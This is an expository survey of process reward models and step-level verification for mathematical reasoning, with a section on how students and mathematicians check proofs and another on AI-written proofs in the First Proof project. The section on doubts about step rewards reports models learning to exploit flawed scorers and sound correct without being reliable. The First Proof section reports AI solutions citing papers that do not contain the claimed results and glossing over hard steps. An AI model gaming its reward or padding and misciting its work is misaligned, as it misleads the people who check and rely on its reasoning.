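In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared two ways of labelling the steps of a solution. The solutions came from a language model with 70 billion parameters working on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For an *outcome-supervised* scorer, they labelled every step of a solution correct if its final answer was right. For a *process-supervised* scorer, people looked for the first major mistake in each solution. Steps before the mistake were labelled correct, and the step containing it and all later steps were labelled incorrect.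 After cleaning, this gave 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

The team then generated 96 solutions to each test problem and chose one. The last column of the table counts only solutions with the right final answer.

| Method of choosing | Wrong final answer | Right answer, but a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome-supervised scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process-supervised scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |

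Both scorers removed more than half of the hidden errors, and the difference between them is too small to mean much. The 3.5% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether one rater or both had to object to a step. The process-supervised scorer was also trained starting from the outcome-supervised one, because there were few human labels. Surprisingly, the outcome-supervised scorer's predictions matched the human step labels better than they matched the labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K.

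In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for human step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They used MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and gathered 800,000 step labels, which they published as PRM800K. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the problems, significantly better than the outcome-supervised model. They also found that carefully choosing which solutions people labeled made the labels more useful.

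Many later researchers have kept the convention of marking only the first error. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), they do so because it may be unclear what it means for a step to be correct after a mistake. For example, a later step can follow logically from a false line and still be false.

### Labels from repeated completion

Hundreds of thousands of human labels are expensive. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains the most common substitute, Monte Carlo estimation. A model called the completer repeatedly continues the solution from a given step, and the step's label is the share of attempts that reach the known answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step gets 0.75. Some developers convert this fraction into a yes-or-no label, while *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains the scorer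 on the fraction itself.

A binary search can locate the first error without an estimate at every step. If the completer can still reach the right answer from the middle of a failed solution, the error probably comes later, so the search moves to the second half. A 16-step solution takes about four estimates. The bank customer found the wrong addition the same way. With this method, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) produced over 1.5 million labels without human annotation.

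Human labels mainly reflect whether a step is valid, while Monte Carlo labels measure how often the completer reaches the right answer from that step. Suppose a trace simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. A person would mark the step wrong, but almost every continuation will end with the right answer, so the Monte Carlo label will be close to 1.

A valid step can get a bad label too. If the completer solves a hard problem only 10% of the time after a correct first step, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight attempts fail and the step is labeled 0. A stronger completer would give the same step a better label.

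*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that scorers trained on Monte Carlo labels did worse than those trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. The judge and the Monte Carlo estimate agreed about where the error was in about 40% of the 860,000 labelled solutions. A scorer trained on only those solutions located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. But all three scorers did almost equally well at choosing the best of several solutions, so a scorer can be good at picking right answers and still be poor at finding wrong steps.

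Newer methods take labels from other sources. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label steps, then trains a verifier that reads only ordinary language. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing process reward models usually failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. Human labels are still important for testing. Hard2Verify and ProcessBench both use them, and in ProcessBench people marked the first error, if any, in each solution.

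### Turning step scores into a verdict

A verifier that accepts or rejects a whole solution needs to combine its step scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies them, treating each as the probability that a step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. If the same text is cut into five steps and each still gets 0.95, the product is 0.77. A verifier that accepts anything above 0.7 would reject the ten-step version and accept the five-step one.

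If the step scores were perfect, their product would not depend on how the argument was divided into steps. Ten small steps, each with a 95% chance of being correct given the ones before it, have a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of all being correct. Merging them in pairs gives five steps with a 0.95², or about 90%, chance each, and the product is still about 60%. But a learned scorer may give a long step the same score as a short one, so multiplying the scores favours arguments written in fewer, larger steps, where errors are also easiest to hide.

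Other rules have different weaknesses. In an invented example, solution A has one very doubtful step, the third, and solution B has ten mildly doubtful steps.

| Solution | Product | Minimum | Mean | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one step at 0.05, nine at 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| B: ten steps at 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B cut into five steps at 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

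With the minimum step score, a proof rates only as well as its worst step. The minimum doesn't automatically fall with more steps, but each extra step gives the scorer another chance to mark a correct step too low. With the mean, nine easy steps can make up for a wrong one, so an author could raise the score by adding trivial lines.

Taking the last score makes sense if each score covers everything up to that point, as the labels of Uesato and colleagues do. A good scorer would then keep A's score low from the third step on, and the 0.99 at the end would be a mistake. Multiplying such scores would count the same early doubt again at every later step. The last score also suits labels that measure the chance of success, because that chance can rise again after a difficult passage. Taking the minimum would penalise the solution for the difficulty even if it recovered.

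*Beyond Correctness* (2025) compared several rules for choosing which solutions to train a model on. Taking the mean of the step scores gave better results than taking the minimum (50.9%) or the sum (50.6%). The researchers argue that the minimum reacts too strongly to a single badly scored step, and that the sum favours long solutions. Tolerating a badly scored step is reasonable when selecting training data, since a few flawed examples do little harm, but it is much riskier when deciding whether a proof holds.

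### Four ways to cut a text

The simplest method is to cut at line breaks or blank lines. This takes no extra work, but it makes the scores depend on layout. An author could write the ten-step proof about 51 numbers as a single paragraph, and the scorer would treat it as one step. Developers can instead train a model to write labels such as "Step 1". *PRPO* (2026) points out that relying on these labels works poorly for models without that training.

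A fixed length is harder to manipulate. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each step roughly the same number of tokens and extends it to the next line break. If that would produce too many steps, it makes all of them longer, so a very long trace gets coarser steps even if its reasoning is no simpler.

The third method starts a new step where the model becomes less certain of its next word. Before writing each word, a model assigns a probability to every possible choice. The spread of those probabilities, or entropy, is low when one word is almost certain and high when many are plausible. *PRPO* cuts at the sharpest rises in entropy, subject to a minimum distance between cuts, on the theory that these rises mark decisions in the reasoning. But a model can make a mistake with complete confidence, and this method would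 then leave the mistake in the middle of a long step.

A model can also learn to draw the boundaries by meaning. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) concerns agents that operate software through its buttons and menus. A second model reads the instruction and the agent's responses, then groups consecutive actions that appear to serve the same subgoal. Two attempts at the same task can have different groups. This method comes closest to how a person would divide the work, but it adds another model that can make mistakes.

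Once they have cut a trace into steps, Li and colleagues measure how much each step raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, rather than whether the step is valid or how likely it is to lead to success. Only 4% of steps raised that probability by more than 0.5. By penalising steps that added little, they reduced the average length of a small model's traces by 56%, while its accuracy rose from 42.3% to 46.5%. Shorter traces could save a reader a lot of time, but a step that adds nothing to the model's confidence may still be essential to the reader. If the model already assigns the correct answer a high probability, the whole justification could look redundant.

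### How many steps to write between checks

A verifier doesn't have to check a text after every step, even if the steps are small. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varies how often a scorer checks the work of another model, the generator, as it solves a problem. The search keeps the best B₁ partial solutions at each check. The generator extends each of these by g − 1 steps, then writes B₂ alternatives for the next step. The scorer compares all the alternatives, and the cycle repeats. When g = 1, the scorer checks every step. When g is the length of a whole solution, the method amounts to choosing among finished solutions.

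The researchers estimate the computation as

C = 2B₁(L/g)[T(g − 1 + B₂)P + αB₂Q].

Here L is the number of steps in a solution and T is the number of tokens in a step. P and Q are the sizes of the generator and the scorer, and α adjusts for the type of scorer. The first term in the square brackets is the compute used for writing and the second is the compute used for checking.

When B₂ = 4 and the scorer checks every step, the generator writes four versions of each step for every partial solution it keeps. With g = 3, it writes two single steps and then four versions of the third, which makes six steps for every three it advances, or two per step. Writing therefore takes half as much computation. Checking falls to a third, but most of the saving comes from writing fewer alternatives. With 50 tokens per step, a generator of 7 billion parameters, a scorer of 1.5 billion and α = 1, checking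 accounts for less than 1% of the computation, partly because the formula counts the computation for producing a score but not for reading the step.

Whether fewer checks hurt accuracy depends on how reliable the generator is. Suppose the generator needs three correct steps in a row and a perfect verifier checks its work. Whenever the verifier finds an error, the generator rewrites everything since the last check.

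| Chance that a step is correct | Steps written, checking each one | Steps written, checking every three |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 24 |

Waiting to check barely hurts the strong generator, while the weak one writes four times as much. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained for mathematics, did best with a check every three steps, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with one every two. Llama-3.2-3B, which has no special mathematical training, needed a check after every step on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

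On MATH-500, the strongest generator reached about 88% accuracy with a check every three steps. Checking every step took four times as much computation and reached about 87.5%. More than half of the changes in score over two steps were smaller than 1% of the scale, which may explain why so many checks were unnecessary. Splitting the text at blank lines evidently produced steps too small for the scorer to make use of.

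These figures measure how efficiently a search finds right answers, not whether the text would convince a reader. An undetected error doesn't count against the search if the final answer is right. A person checking the finished solution would still have to read all of it, however many checks the search skipped.

### Choosing the interval for each problem

Harder problems seem to need more frequent checks, though the evidence is mixed. Within MATH, Chen and colleagues found that the longest interval between checks that preserved accuracy shrank as the problems got harder. On problems from AIME, a more difficult competition, checking less often tended to work better when plenty of computation was available. Chen and colleagues suggest that wider exploration may help more on these problems, or that the scorer may be less reliable on them.

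The interval between checks was chosen for each level of difficulty using 250 separate problems. In one comparison, this gave 89.9% accuracy with 46% of the computation used when checking every step, which gave 89.3%.

*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) estimates the difficulty of each problem before choosing the interval between checks. With equal computation, this method solved 78.5% of MATH-500, compared with 76.1% for checking every step and 73.8% for scoring only whole solutions. On AIME it scored 36.7% rather than 33.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

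Their theory predicts that frequent checks should work better once there is enough computation. Their results support this only for hard problems, where checking every step reached 63.1% and scoring whole solutions reached 55.4%. On easy problems, scoring whole solutions still did better, at 89.7% against 87.4%, even with the larger budget. Difficulty therefore looks like a better guide than budget for deciding how often to check.

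### Strict and lenient verifiers

The same steps can also get different verdicts because one verifier is stricter than another. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that write a paragraph about each step before deciding whether it is correct. In one case, Qwen3-8B accepted a step that wrongly simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, repeating the arithmetic in its paragraph without redoing it. In another, it rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area over a trivial point about which side was the length.

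The researchers suspected that the verifier was leaning towards a verdict before it wrote the paragraph. To test this, they had it check each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times. They looked at its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, at the blank line just before the paragraph on the wrong step, and calculated the average difference between runs that caught the error and runs that missed it. Adding this difference to the activations made the verifier stricter, and in the first case it found the correct result, x + 59.

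Making the verifier stricter everywhere caught more errors but raised more false alarms. The full method, VerifySteer, therefore first estimates whether the whole solution is likely to be correct, then makes the verifier more lenient or stricter to match. It intervenes only at boundaries where the activations point in the opposite direction. On Hard2Verify, it raised Qwen3-8B's balanced F1 score by 2.2 points over a vote among several readings, using a seventh of the computation.

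This finding makes a verifier's written explanation weaker evidence that it has checked a step. If the verdict is already partly settled at the blank line, a fluent explanation after it may only justify that verdict. Boundaries therefore reveal the verifier's leaning as well as marking where one step ends.

### Doubts about rewarding steps

A scorer that helps to select solutions may fail as a training target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that if the scorer rewards plausible steps instead of valid ones, a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that the scorer has systematic flaws, which a model trained on its scores learns to exploit. The same selection effect arises when someone generates arguments until a verifier accepts one, except that training makes the successful tricks permanent.

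*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) found that step rewards did not help teach models to work out a conclusion from given premises, or to say that the premises were not enough. The researchers cut traces at sentence ends, line breaks and explicit step tags, and took scores from a language model acting as judge, from rules that checked intermediate values, and from entropy. They also tried several ways of combining these scores with a reward for the final answer. None of these approaches worked on any of the three models or two datasets, and even a plausible reward for one kind of problem didn't carry over to the other.

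The tasks were learnable. One model reached 99.3% on the algebra problems when the researchers instead added a correct solution to each group of attempts during training. But all three models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the problems were artificial. The failure shows only that a reasonable-looking step reward can be useless.

### Replies to the doubts

Training on final answers may already reward steps. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, a model writes a group of solutions to the same problem. Training then makes solutions that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that this is equivalent to a form of Monte Carlo step scoring whenever solutions in the group begin with the same words.

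Suppose three of six solutions are right, so each right one gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Three of the six share an opening, and two of those are right, so the shared words receive +1, +1 and −1, for a total of +1. The effect on training is the same as scoring the opening by its success rate of two in three, which is above the group's average of one in two. A step here runs from one point where the solutions diverge to the next, so nobody has to choose the boundaries. The proof assumes a single update for each batch of solutions and equal weight for every token.

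This avoids a learned scorer that the model could exploit, but it measures only the chance of success. A model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes would still get full credit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead uses programmed checks on each step, based on the input and output types each operation declares. These checks are harder to fool, but they cover only what a programmer can specify in advance.

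Developers can also count step rewards only when the final answer is correct, as Li and colleagues do, so that a model gains nothing from plausible steps that lead to a wrong answer. This works for problems with a known numerical answer. But in a proof, the conclusion is known from the start, and a flawed argument can reach it as easily as a sound one.

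## How people read and check proofs

A referee reads a proof to decide whether each line follows, which education researchers call proof validation. They distinguish it from comprehension, where the reader assumes the proof is correct and tries to understand it. Most of their evidence about validation comes from small experiments with short proofs, and several of those experiments used the same four arguments.

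### Students judging proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates who had just started a course on writing proofs. Some were mathematics majors and others planned to teach the subject. Each student judged four arguments that earlier students had written for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n:

- The muddled argument treats odd and even values of n² separately and makes several mistakes in the algebra.
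- The case argument supposes that n is not a multiple of 3, so that n is 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and finds that n² isn't a multiple of 3 either way.
- The gap argument writes n² = 3x as n·n = 3x and concludes at once that 3 divides n.
- The converse argument says that n = 3m and works out that n² is a multiple of 3, which is the theorem backwards.

Selden and Selden count only the case argument as a proof. Of the students' 32 first verdicts, 15 were right, 8 were wrong and 9 were undecided. They did worst on the converse argument, which only two of them rejected at first. Its one serious mistake is in the second line, and the algebra after that is tidy. The students mostly looked for local slips, such as a letter with two meanings, and seldom asked whether the argument as a whole proved the right thing. One spent 15 minutes on the muddled argument and then accepted it, objecting only to a point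 of notation.

By the end of the interview, 26 of the 32 verdicts were right. The interviewer, who also taught the course, kept asking questions but never revealed which arguments were proofs. One student defended the converse argument, was silent for half a minute, and then said it wasn't a proof because its author had never shown that n was a multiple of 3. The questions may have caused the improvement, but the students also had more time and could compare all four arguments. They evidently knew enough to reject most of the bad arguments but had not used that knowledge on a first reading.

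Only the two students who had proved the theorem themselves beforehand recognised that the converse argument proved the converse. But trying the problem first can mislead. One of the two read a false start of her own into the muddled argument.

### Mathematicians thinking aloud

Weber (2008) gave the same four arguments to eight research mathematicians, followed by up to four harder ones from number theory, and asked them to think aloud. Seven of the eight worked out the method of proof and the author's assumptions before checking individual lines. This approach made the converse argument quick to reject. One mathematician did so as soon as he read that n = 3m, because the author was assuming the conclusion.

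The mathematicians judged 225 assertions in all.

| What the mathematician did | Assertions |
|---|---|
| Accepted it at once without comment | 122 |
| Accepted it after proving it | 15 |
| Accepted it after finding an informal reason | 33 |
| Accepted it after trying examples | 19 |
| Accepted it for some other reason | 10 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |

One assertion was that a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 can't be a perfect square. One mathematician proved the odd case, the only one that matters, by writing (2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 1, which shows that every odd square leaves remainder 1. Another accepted the assertion after squaring 5, 6, 7 and 8, which gave remainders 1, 0, 1 and 0, and trying 24 as well.

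In 7 of the 19 cases with examples, the reader noticed that the reasoning for one number would work for any other. In the other 12, the reader relied on a pattern, a failed search for a counterexample or, in two cases, a single example. One mathematician accepted that 3^a + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 for every even a after checking only that 3² + 1 = 10. The claim is true, because 3^a is then a power of 9, and 9 leaves remainder 1. But the same check would not have caught a claim that first fails at a = 4.

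Such shortcuts may be sensible when time is short. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that mathematicians sometimes become highly confident of a claim from examples or a trusted source, and sometimes are still not fully convinced after reading a proof.

None of the mathematicians in Weber's experiment did research in number theory, which may have affected how they read. A specialist in analysis said that he could rely on intuition in his own subject but had to check every step elsewhere. Another said that he would read more carefully in his own field and would probably just believe a published proof in an unfamiliar one.

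### Where readers look

Thinking aloud can change how people read, and readers can't report habits they haven't noticed. For *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock therefore recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University. Each person read six short arguments on a screen, including the four about multiples of 3, and judged whether each was valid.

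Three of the arguments contained clear mistakes. The mathematicians always rejected these arguments, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54 verdicts, just over half. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how long they spent reading, so the students weren't simply rushing.

The students spent 55% of their time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. Both groups looked at the formulas for about the same number of seconds, but the mathematicians spent more time on the words, which contain most of the logic.

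On average, the mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines 79 times per argument, compared with 53 for the students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason that leads from one line to the next, which education researchers call a warrant.

They tested this on a flawed proof that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1. The proof starts with the assumption that there are only finitely many such primes, and the next step is that they can be listed. The reader has to supply the warrant for that step, which is that any finite set can be listed. The mistake comes later, in the claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. This fails for 9, whose only prime factor is 3.

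Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers looked from a line to the one above and back. On average, each mathematician made 14.9 more of these movements where a line needed a warrant than where it didn't, while each student made 5.0 more. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.046). If these counts are totals, they may also exaggerate the effect. Six of the eight transitions between lines needed a warrant, so someone who looked back more often everywhere would also show a larger difference. The evidence that experts look back more is therefore stronger than the evidence for why they do.

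### Do mathematicians skim first?

Several of Weber's mathematicians said they read a proof through quickly for the overall idea before going back for the details. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) used the term "zooming out" for attending to the larger structure and "zooming in" for filling gaps between lines. Mejia-Ramos and Weber then surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014), and the answers largely agreed with the earlier interviews.

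The eye movements were evidence that the mathematicians did not skim a proof before reading it closely. On average, half of their reading time had passed before they first looked at the last line, which someone skimming would have reached much sooner. One participant said afterwards that she usually scanned a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements didn't match her description.

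Weber and Mejia-Ramos objected in 2013 that Inglis and Alcock had averaged over different proofs, which can hide skimming. A reader who reaches the last line after 10% of the reading time on one proof and 90% on another averages 50%, despite having skimmed the first proof. Weber and Mejia-Ramos reanalysed the data and concluded that mathematicians did skim. Inglis and Alcock replied that this analysis rested on an invalid assumption and that the data still contained no evidence of skimming. Because short proofs might give readers little reason to skim, Inglis and Alcock later tracked mathematicians reading whole research papers and again found no evidence of skimming, according to *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (2018).

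The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because readers can check a proof's structure without a full first pass. A reader can often identify the method from the opening words. One of Weber's mathematicians read "Suppose to the contrary" and recognised a proof by contradiction. Another glanced ahead only to make sure that a case for even numbers would follow the one for odd numbers. An author can make this check easier by naming the method and listing the cases at the start.

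### When experts disagree

Three groups of researchers have collected verdicts on the arguments about multiples of 3. The table gives the number of readers who accepted each argument. The counts for Selden and Selden's students are based on their final verdicts.

| Argument | Selden and Selden: 8 students | Inglis and Alcock: 18 students | Weber: 8 mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock: 12 mathematicians |
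|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Case | 8 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Gap | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Converse | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The mathematicians all rejected the muddled and converse arguments but disagreed about the other two. Some objected to how the case argument was presented. All eight of Weber's mathematicians saw that a standard theorem would fill the hole in the gap argument: if a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. But they disagreed about whether the student could take that theorem for granted. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it, and one wouldn't decide without knowing whether the student's course had covered the theorem.

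For *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 mathematicians to judge a single argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who accepted it usually still did so after the researchers showed them a reason others had given for rejecting it, so most of them had not simply overlooked a flaw they would have considered fatal. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity.

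The philosopher Marcus Giaquinto disputes that conclusion. In *Mathematical proof* (2016), he argues that the data do not rule out an objective standard, because people can disagree about how to apply a standard even when one exists.

Mathematicians also agree much more about ordinary proofs than about unusual ones. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that 62% of them accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% a purely visual one. More than 98% agreed on the other three, accepting two textbook proofs and rejecting an argument from examples. Many also knew that colleagues might not share their views on the two unusual proofs. Together, the experiments suggest that experts agree about clearly good and clearly bad arguments and differ most over gaps and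 unfamiliar methods.

This is a problem for anyone who uses one expert's verdicts to measure how good a verifier is. Of Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians, 7 accepted the case argument and 5 rejected it. Two of them chosen at random would agree with a probability of

(7 × 6 + 5 × 4) / (12 × 11) = 62/132,

or about 47%. A program that rejected this argument would be raising a false alarm by one mathematician's standard and correctly catching a bad proof by another's. When researchers keep only the arguments on which experts agree, as Barkallah and colleagues did with the First Proof solutions, they get reliable labels but lose exactly these cases. They could instead ask each expert to say whether the fault is a false claim or a missing reason, and tell them beforehand which theorems the author may use.

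How mathematicians check a proof also depends on who wrote it. Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Four said they were quicker to assume a strange step was wrong if a student had written it, and would work harder to find a justification if a colleague had. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* reports the same tendency in an experiment where nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether the researchers attributed them to a mathematician or a student. Giving the author the benefit of the doubt should reduce false alarms, but it makes missed errors more likely.

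### Proofs in levels

If readers lose time looking for structure and for missing reasons, an author could include both in the proof. The mathematics educator Uri Leron proposed in 1983 that authors write proofs in levels. The top level gives the main line of the argument in a few sentences, and each lower level fills in details assumed in the level above. Leron wanted to help students see the idea before the technicalities.

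The computer scientist Leslie Lamport had a different aim in *How to Write a Proof* (1995). He wanted a format that would make it harder to prove things that aren't true. In his system, the number in brackets gives a step's level and the next number gives its position. The case argument could look like this:

```
ASSUME: n² is a multiple of 3, and n is not.
PROVE:  A contradiction.

⟨1⟩1. n = 3k + 1 or n = 3k + 2 for some whole number k.
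      PROOF: n is not a multiple of 3.
⟨1⟩2. If n = 3k + 1, then n² is not a multiple of 3.
      ⟨2⟩1. n² = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1
      ⟨2⟩2. Q.E.D.
            PROOF: By ⟨2⟩1, n² is 1 more than a multiple of 3.
⟨1⟩3. If n = 3k + 2, then n² is not a multiple of 3.
      ⟨2⟩1. n² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1
      ⟨2⟩2. Q.E.D.
            PROOF: By ⟨2⟩1, n² is 1 more than a multiple of 3.
⟨1⟩4. Q.E.D.
      PROOF: ⟨1⟩1, ⟨1⟩2 and ⟨1⟩3 contradict the assumption.
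```

A reader can check that the four top-level steps would prove the theorem before looking at any algebra. Someone who doubts one of those steps can go down a level, and an expert can skip that level. Every step also names the earlier steps it uses, so the reader doesn't have to search for them. Someone writing the gap argument in this format would have had to justify "3 divides n", and would have noticed that they had no justification.

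Lamport reports that, while preparing a class, he expanded a half-page textbook proof of the Schröder–Bernstein theorem, a basic result about the sizes of infinite sets. After five pages he realised that the proof was wrong. About twenty years later he reread the textbook version and could find no mistake, but he found the error again within minutes of starting to rewrite the proof in his format. This is one anecdote about a writer who had reason to suspect an error. It suggests that writing out the levels exposes mistakes to the author, but a reader of the finished text may still miss them.

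In a 2014 experiment, Fuller and colleagues tested whether structured proofs improve students' comprehension. Students who read a proof in Leron's format were better at recognising a good summary of it, but did no better on other questions. Some complained of having to jump between levels to connect its parts. This complaint fits eye-tracking evidence, which suggests that expert readers mostly connect neighbouring lines. If an author moves the justification for a claim to a lower level further down the page, the reader has to look further to find it.

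### Explanations from the author or the reader

Alcock tried adding explanations to proofs instead of rearranging them. Her e-Proofs showed a proof on a series of screens, with some lines greyed out, arrows and boxes marking the connections, and a recorded commentary. But when Roy, Alcock and Inglis tested them, students who studied an e-Proof learned no more than students who studied the ordinary written proof, and remembered less later. One possible reason is that the commentary explained connections the students would otherwise have had to work out themselves.

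Training the reader worked better. Inglis and Alcock describe earlier research on self-explanation, in which readers explain to themselves how each statement relates to what they already know. Successful physics students did this without prompting. School pupils who explained a biology text to themselves learned more than pupils who read it twice. In another experiment, a short training package raised comprehension scores by 30%.

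Hodds, Alcock and Inglis applied the method to proofs in *Self-explanation training improves proof comprehension* (2014). They gave students a short booklet that taught them to ask how each line followed from earlier ones. In three experiments, with no change to the proofs themselves, trained students wrote better explanations and scored higher on comprehension tests. Their eye movements suggested they were working harder, and the benefit lasted beyond the day of the training. The training encouraged students to do what the mathematicians at Loughborough already seemed to do when they looked back.

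### How much detail to write

People can hold only a few separate items in mind at once, which helps explain why one reader can easily fill a gap in a proof that another can't fill at all. An expert who reads "n·n = 3x, so 3 divides n" recalls one theorem about primes. A student who doesn't know that theorem has to keep track of two possible remainders, the algebra for each and the goal, all without writing anything down. Smaller steps should help the student by putting those items on the page.

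According to Inglis and Alcock, when a proof leaves a warrant unstated, the reader has to notice that a reason is missing, work out what it is and judge whether it holds. If the author states the warrant, the reader only has to judge it. But Inglis and Alcock warn that a reader who never has to work anything out may stop thinking about the text. They also suggest replacing some symbols with words, so that students pay less attention to the algebra and more to the logic.

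Extra detail may hinder an expert. Help that benefits beginners can distract people who already know the material, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. The expert has to read the student's two cases and match them to a theorem that already settles the question. Like the cost model for step size, this effect implies that no single version of a proof will suit everyone. However, Inglis and Alcock raise the effect only as a possibility for proofs and say that it needs testing.

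The experiments on e-Proofs, structured proofs and self-explanation also measured comprehension, and their students had good reason to assume that the proofs were correct. Students who understand a proof better may not be better at finding errors in it. Self-explanation could plausibly help with both, since a reader who asks why each line follows should sometimes find that it doesn't. But a persuasive commentary could also lead a reader to accept a false step, and a student who fully understands the idea of the case argument could still overlook a wrong coefficient in it. To find out which formats make proofs easier to check, researchers would have to plant errors in some of the proofs and record missed errors, false alarms and reading time for readers of different skill.

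## Whether readers catch errors in machine-written reasoning

The students and mathematicians in those experiments read arguments written by people, and their reading habits may work less well on machine-written text. Mathematicians tend to give a colleague the benefit of the doubt. Clear writing is usually some evidence that the author understands the subject, but language models write just as fluently when the argument is wrong.

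### What the First Proof referees found

First Proof, a project that sets AI systems problems from mathematicians' unpublished research, began in February 2026 with ten problems. There was no formal grading; people had a week to try the problems and then discussed the answers on a message board. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) quotes one organiser, Mohammed Abouzaid, on mistakes that no person who knew what the words meant would make. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who was not involved, thought AI had solved perhaps eight of the ten problems but had also produced thousands of pages of "garbage". Some solutions cited a published result as if it were stronger than it is. In others, the crucial mistake was deep inside a tedious calculation.

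For the second batch, the organisers ran four systems themselves and recruited 30 experts to referee the 39 solutions. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues report in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was flawless or needed only minor repairs. The referees repeatedly complained that the solutions covered routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions justified a key claim by appealing to "standard arguments", and some cited papers that don't contain the claimed result.

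The detail was therefore missing where the referees needed it most. A false citation takes only one line to write, but to check it the referee has to find the paper and read enough of it to be sure that the result isn't there. Three of the four systems were academic programs built around public models. These programs tried to check citations, but many bad ones got through.

The referees called a gap minor if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it and that nobody would need to review the fix. Even with this rule, they often disagreed. Barkallah and colleagues left one system with many errors out of their grading benchmark, and the referees agreed on only 16 of the remaining 30 or so solutions.

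The scoring for the third batch, released in October 2026, took the reader's time into account. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank page or an openly partial result scored zero. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost one, submitting would raise a system's expected score only when its answer was more likely to be right than wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number of correct solutions, including those with minor errors, for the five systems: nine for ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra, four for MerLean, three for Siege and none for Humanize. Siege declined to answer five of the problems, and three of the five solutions it submitted were correct. The problems and scoring had changed too much for a fair comparison with the second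 batch.

### A proof that its reader gave up on

A correct proof can also take too much work to check. In *Even more on AI and math*, a theoretical computer scientist describes a problem they posed in 2015 but could not solve. A colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, gave it to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and suggested which way the answer might go. The model produced a proof in about an hour, on its first attempt.

The proof was more than seven pages long. It looked well written, but it gave little intuition and introduced more notation than the author could keep in mind, despite working in that area. Both researchers had the model search the proof for faults and test it on many examples, and the model found none. The author suspected that the proof was right but couldn't follow it, and decided it would be easier to prove the theorem from scratch. The resulting proof is two pages long and establishes a slightly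 stronger result.

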